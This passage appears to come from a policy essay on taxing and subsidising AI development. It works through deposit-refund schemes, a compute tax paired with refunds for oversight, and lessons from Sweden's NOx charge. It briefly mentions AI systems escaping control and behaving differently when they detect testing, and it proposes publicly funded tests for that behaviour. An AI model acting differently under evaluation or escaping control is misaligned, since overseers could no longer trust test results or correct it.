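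People who never use AI have the best case against a subsidy, since they would help pay for it and still bear any remaining risk. Future generations are in a similar position if the government borrows the money, because they will repay part of it without having had any say. But they also have the most to lose from a catastrophe that prevents them from being born.

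## Can a tax and a subsidy be combined to cover each other's weaknesses?

A government can tax something easy to observe, such as training compute, and return part of the money to developers that prove they check their systems well. A compute tax alone limits how much developers build but doesn't reward care, and a subsidy alone does the reverse. The combination does both, and if the government sets both rates correctly, the result is the same as under an ideal tax on risk. The government still needs honest measures of oversight and a good estimate of how much harm oversight prevents, but mistakes about either do less damage than under a subsidy alone.

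### Deposits and refunds

A deposit on a drinks bottle works in a similar way. The shopper pays it when buying the drink and gets it back by returning the bottle. Someone who throws the bottle away outdoors loses the deposit, so it acts as a tax on littering without anyone having to catch litterers.

Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, show that the idea can also work for factory emissions that nobody can measure. The government taxes the factory's output and subsidizes its clean inputs, such as labour and equipment:

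tax per unit of output = *D* / *e*

subsidy per unit of clean input = *D* × *c* / *e*

Here *D* is the harm from one more unit of emissions, *e* is the extra output from one more unit of emissions, and *c* is the extra output from one more unit of clean input. Suppose *D* is $6, *e* is 3 and *c* is 2. The tax is then $2 per unit of output, and the subsidy is $4 per unit of clean input. A factory with 10 units of clean input and 5 of emissions makes 35 units of output. It pays $70 in tax and receives $40 in subsidy. The difference, $30, is what a tax of $6 on each unit of emissions would have raised.

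The tax and the refund can have different rates and apply to different things, so a government could tax compute, which cloud providers record, and pay refunds for oversight. A risk tax alone discourages developers from looking for danger. If the tax works as a refundable deposit, developers start out owing the full amount and have to produce evidence of care to lower it.

Fullerton and Wolverton warn that a government may struggle to identify every clean input, and that a generous refund can tempt people to steal waste and hand it in. The deposit also has to cover imports. If an industry produces several pollutants, the deposit has to match the worst one, with partial refunds for the others. For AI, the deposit would have to reflect the most dangerous system a developer could build with the compute.

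A safety credit funded by general taxation is a poor substitute, because most of the people paying the "deposit" are not AI developers. When only one industry pollutes, Fullerton and Wolverton recommend placing the deposit on that industry's output.

### The combined policy in the worked example

In the original example, each unit of AI does harm of 8 without oversight, and each unit of effort (*a*) prevents 2 of that harm. If the government charges a deposit of 8 per unit of scale and refunds 2*a*, the developer pays a net 8 − 2*a* per unit, the same as under the ideal risk tax, so it again chooses effort of 2 and a scale of 7.

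Welfare is therefore 49 again. The government collects 56 and returns 28, so it keeps 28, the same amount the risk tax would raise. It doesn't have to measure this developer's risk, but it does need to know the 8 and the 2. It could estimate these for the whole industry, but then two developers with the same scale and effort would pay the same even if one built much more dangerous systems.

### False claims and ineffective oversight

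Relabelling does little damage under the combined policy. If the developer padded its claims at the Chinese rate described earlier, scale would rise from 7 to 7.6 and welfare would fall from 49 to 48.6. Under the subsidy alone, the same padding would lower welfare from 33 to 27.5, because the developer is already building far too much and each extra unit does more damage.

Inventing effort is a more serious problem. If the developer claimed effort of 2 while doing nothing, welfare would be 32 under the combined policy, less than the 36 from a deposit with no refund. If it claimed effort of 4, the refund would cancel the deposit and welfare would fall to 20, as if there were no policy. The government should cap the refund at the deposit, so that even complete fraud could do no worse than undo the policy. With no deposit, a false claim of 2 would lower welfare to zero.

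The government may also be wrong about how much harm oversight prevents. The table shows welfare for three possibilities.

| Policy | Each unit of effort prevents 2 | It prevents 0.5 | It prevents nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Subsidy of 2*a*, no deposit | 33 | 0 | −11 |
| Deposit of 8, no refund | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Deposit of 8, refund of *a* | 45.3 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Deposit of 8, refund of 2*a* | 49 | 28 | 21 |

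Even if oversight achieves nothing, the full deposit and refund are slightly better than no policy. But the government would then be paying for useless work, and would do better to keep the deposit and pay no refund. If the government thinks effort is equally likely to prevent 2 of harm or none, the smaller refund gives the highest average, 39.1. A government could start with a low refund and raise it for kinds of oversight that prove effective.

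### Eyal and Arbel's four-part proposal

Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* proposes a different mix of taxes and subsidies. As the tax scholar Narotzki describes it, developers would receive tax benefits for safety research, and customers would receive credits for buying AI that meets safety standards. Developers that failed to meet the standards would pay escalating penalties, and the government would spend that money on independent safety research and benchmarks.

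The research credit would cover work such as alignment research, interpretability and testing systems against attack. Arbel accepts that the big AI companies have plenty of money, but argues that a credit could still change which project a research director assigns the next team or cluster of chips to. As with other credits for safety work, this is plausible mainly for projects that a company is already close to doing.

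Arbel suggests that the customer credit could be 10 percent of the price of tokens from a certified system. Tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products for the American market, and Arbel expects foreign AI developers to respond similarly. The credit is therefore the part of the proposal that best addresses leakage. However, it would do nothing about a dangerous system that a developer used only internally, and it would make certified AI cheaper, so people would use more of it.

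Suppose certification requires effort of 2 in the worked example. A credit just above 2 per unit would lead the developer to qualify. Scale would stay at 10 and welfare would be 40, but the credit would cost the government 20. A surcharge just above 2 on uncertified systems would also lead the developer to qualify. Scale would fall to 9, welfare would be 45, and the government would spend nothing. Foreign developers selling in the country would have the same reason to qualify under either policy.

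This surcharge resembles Eyal and Arbel's penalties, which they model on Pigouvian taxes. But a developer that meets the standard pays no penalty for the harm it still causes, so it builds more than the 7 units it would build under a tax on harm. Penalties after an accident would also do little to prevent a catastrophe. Taking back a $10 million research credit, for example, would add almost nothing to the incentive to avoid $34 billion of expected harm.

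The published version of the proposal, *Racing to Safety*, puts less weight on penalties, and its abstract no longer mentions escalating penalties. It argues that tax incentives can reward safety research "without making capability research unprofitable". This approach makes the plan easier to pass, but it gives up the main advantage of a deposit, which is to discourage development whose harm exceeds its benefit.

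Using penalties to pay for public research is the weakest part of the plan, because the money would run out if every developer obeyed the rules. The surcharge in the example would then raise nothing, whereas a deposit still brings in 28 when the developer does exactly what the government wants.

### Should a tax on chips fund safety research?

Jones ends the paper on AI's existential risk by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. Both the tax and the research spending can make sense, but there is no reason to expect the best tax to raise exactly the amount that governments should spend on research.

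The best tax rate depends on how much harm another chip is likely to do, while the best safety research budget depends on how much harm another dollar of research would prevent. In Jones's model, the best budget is zero if spending can't reduce the risk, however large the risk is. The case for a tax would then be especially strong, because building less would be the only way to reduce the risk.

In the earlier research example, the three developers do no oversight of their own. A tax of 8 per unit would raise 144 from them, and the research would cost 30. If the research succeeded, harm per unit and the best tax would both fall to 6. The tax would then raise 126, even if no other research was worth funding.

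A large tax could also raise far more than researchers could use. A 5 percent tax on $400 billion of chip sales would bring in $20 billion, 50 times the combined pay of the 1,000 safety researchers in the earlier example. Much of the money would go to higher salaries.

The revenue could also fall just when research is most needed. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. More efficient training also lets developers build more capable systems with the same chips. A better plan would be to set the research budget separately, pay for it with the chip tax, and let the general budget cover any shortfall or keep any surplus.

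France tried something similar with air pollution in 1990, when it began to charge large combustion plants and used the money for cleaner equipment and research. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, report that the scheme had no measured effect on emissions of nitrogen oxides. The rate was only about 1 percent of Sweden's, and plants did not have to monitor their emissions continuously. The French case is therefore weak evidence about earmarking itself, but a chip tax just high enough to fund a research programme could be too low to change what developers build.

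### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air and acidify lakes, was much more successful. Since 1992, large plants that burn fuel for heat or electricity have paid for each kilogram they emit. The government returns nearly all the money to them in proportion to the useful energy they produce. This reverses the deposit-refund scheme by charging for the harm itself and giving the refund for output.

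According to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxide emissions was originally 40 kronor per kilogram for units producing more than 50 gigawatt-hours a year. The government lowered the threshold to 25 gigawatt-hours by 1997 and raised the charge to 50 kronor in 2008. In 2024 the refund was about 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour. A plant that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours and emitted 0.1 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour would have received 361,000 kronor more than it paid. If it had emitted 0.3 kilograms per megawatt-hour, it would have lost 639,000 kronor.

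Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 percent in the first three years. By 2024 they were about 57 percent below their 1992 level, although progress has stalled since the 2010s. Plants also had to obey emission limits in their permits, so the charge may not explain the whole fall. But emissions from industrial processes that the charge doesn't cover have fallen by only about 18 percent since 1990, while emissions from industrial combustion have halved. Reducing the two may require different technology, so the comparison is only suggestive.

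About a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing. Once plants had to measure their emissions continuously, operators found they could reduce emissions by adjusting how the fuel burned. AI developers might also find cheap improvements if they had to measure how many faults their reviewers missed. But some of the Swedish changes increased other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that the damage from these increases made up about 23 percent of the total cost of the charge.

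The refund made the charge easier for companies to accept, but it also encourages them to produce more. If many small developers in the worked example paid a tax on harm and received the average payment back for each unit they built, effort would be 2, scale 9 and welfare 45, and the government would keep no revenue. Naturvårdsverket's *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift* proposed cutting the refund from 100 to 60 percent of the revenue, partly because the refund subsidizes combustion. It also proposed extending the charge to about 30 exempt boilers at pulp and paper mills.

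A refund of this kind would suit frontier AI poorly, because there are so few developers. Each company gets back part of its own payment, so the charge it really faces is

charge × (1 − company's share of total output)

When Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner studied Sweden's scheme, no owner had ever produced more than 12 percent of the energy. But with three equal AI developers, each would face only two-thirds of the charge. A developer would also lose part of its refund if its rivals became safer, giving it a reason to keep safety methods secret. A refund of 2*a* avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on what other developers do.

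Norway has a fund that instead refunds companies for what they spend on reducing emissions. *Mechanism design for refunding emissions payment* finds that this kind of refund can achieve a given reduction in emissions with a lower fee than an ordinary tax, while refunds based on output require a higher fee. Under either kind of refund, companies rely too much on cleaner technology and too little on producing less. An AI version of Norway's fund would have the usual problem of deciding which spending counts as safety.

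Measurement was much easier in Sweden than it would be for AI. Instruments can measure nitrogen oxides as they leave a plant, and all the plants produce energy, which gives the government a common unit for the refund. Monitoring still cost each plant 140,000 to 193,000 kronor a year in the 1990s. In 2024, 19 of the 288 plants broke the measuring rules, mostly by failing to check their instruments properly. A plant without valid measurements has to use a higher, calculated figure. An AI tax could similarly charge the full deposit when a developer can't document its oversight, but no instrument can measure the chance that a system will escape control.

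### When to use approval or a fixed limit

A deposit large enough to match a catastrophic risk could stop a project even if the developer were entitled to most of the money back. In the earlier example, $2 billion of safety work lowered a project's tax from $34 billion to $3.4 billion and left the developer with a $4.6 billion profit. If the developer had to pay the full $34 billion first, it would have to borrow the $30.6 billion that would later be refunded. At 10 percent interest, waiting a year for the refund would cost about $3.1 billion, and waiting 18 months would use up the entire profit.

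The government could avoid this by checking the safety work first and charging only the remaining $3.4 billion. But if it has to check the work before the project goes ahead, it could also decide whether to allow the project at all. Staged approval is the better choice when training or testing could itself cause a catastrophe. The deposit and refund could still reward better oversight within the limits the regulator approves.

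Like an ordinary tax, the combined policy is worse than a fixed limit when building slightly too much AI would be disastrous. Suppose AI in the worked example turns out to be worth 4 more per unit than the government expected. Under the combined policy, the developer builds 9 units instead of 7. If the ninth unit does harm of 4, building it raises welfare by 1. If it crosses a dangerous threshold and does harm of 100, it lowers welfare by 95. A limit of 8 units would give up the gain of 1 in the first case and prevent the loss of 95 in the second.

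Governments may not know in advance where such a threshold lies, so they may also need the power to stop a project already under way. Arbel supports giving governments both the right to pause AI and the power to tax it, according to AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel*.

### Paying for public testing

Every version of these policies works better if the government knows which kinds of oversight prevent harm. In the earlier example, the government thinks effort is equally likely to prevent 2 units of harm or none, and its best policy without more evidence gives expected welfare of 39.1. If it could first learn from a test whether effort works, it could give a full refund if so and no refund if not, for an average of 42.5. The test is worth up to 3.4 for one developer and about 10 for three, since a single result would help set the refund for all of them.

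Faivre and Cen argue that an AI tax could provide steady funding for this work. They note that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts, so some of the money would have to go to salaries. Sweden's environmental agency kept about 2 percent of what plants owed under its charge in 2024 (about 11 million of 573 million kronor) to cover the cost of running it. Two percent of the $1.5 billion that a large AI company would owe under the House token tax bill would be $30 million, three times the most that Congress set aside for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2026.

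Swedish plants pay for their own monitoring equipment, and AI developers could similarly pay to keep reliable logs. Public money should go to the tests that developers shouldn't control, such as secretly planted faults and checks on whether a system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If the testing agency received a fixed percentage of the tax, it would gain by exaggerating danger, and its budget would shrink as developers became safer. Congress could instead set the agency's budget several years ahead and spend the tax revenue on testing first.
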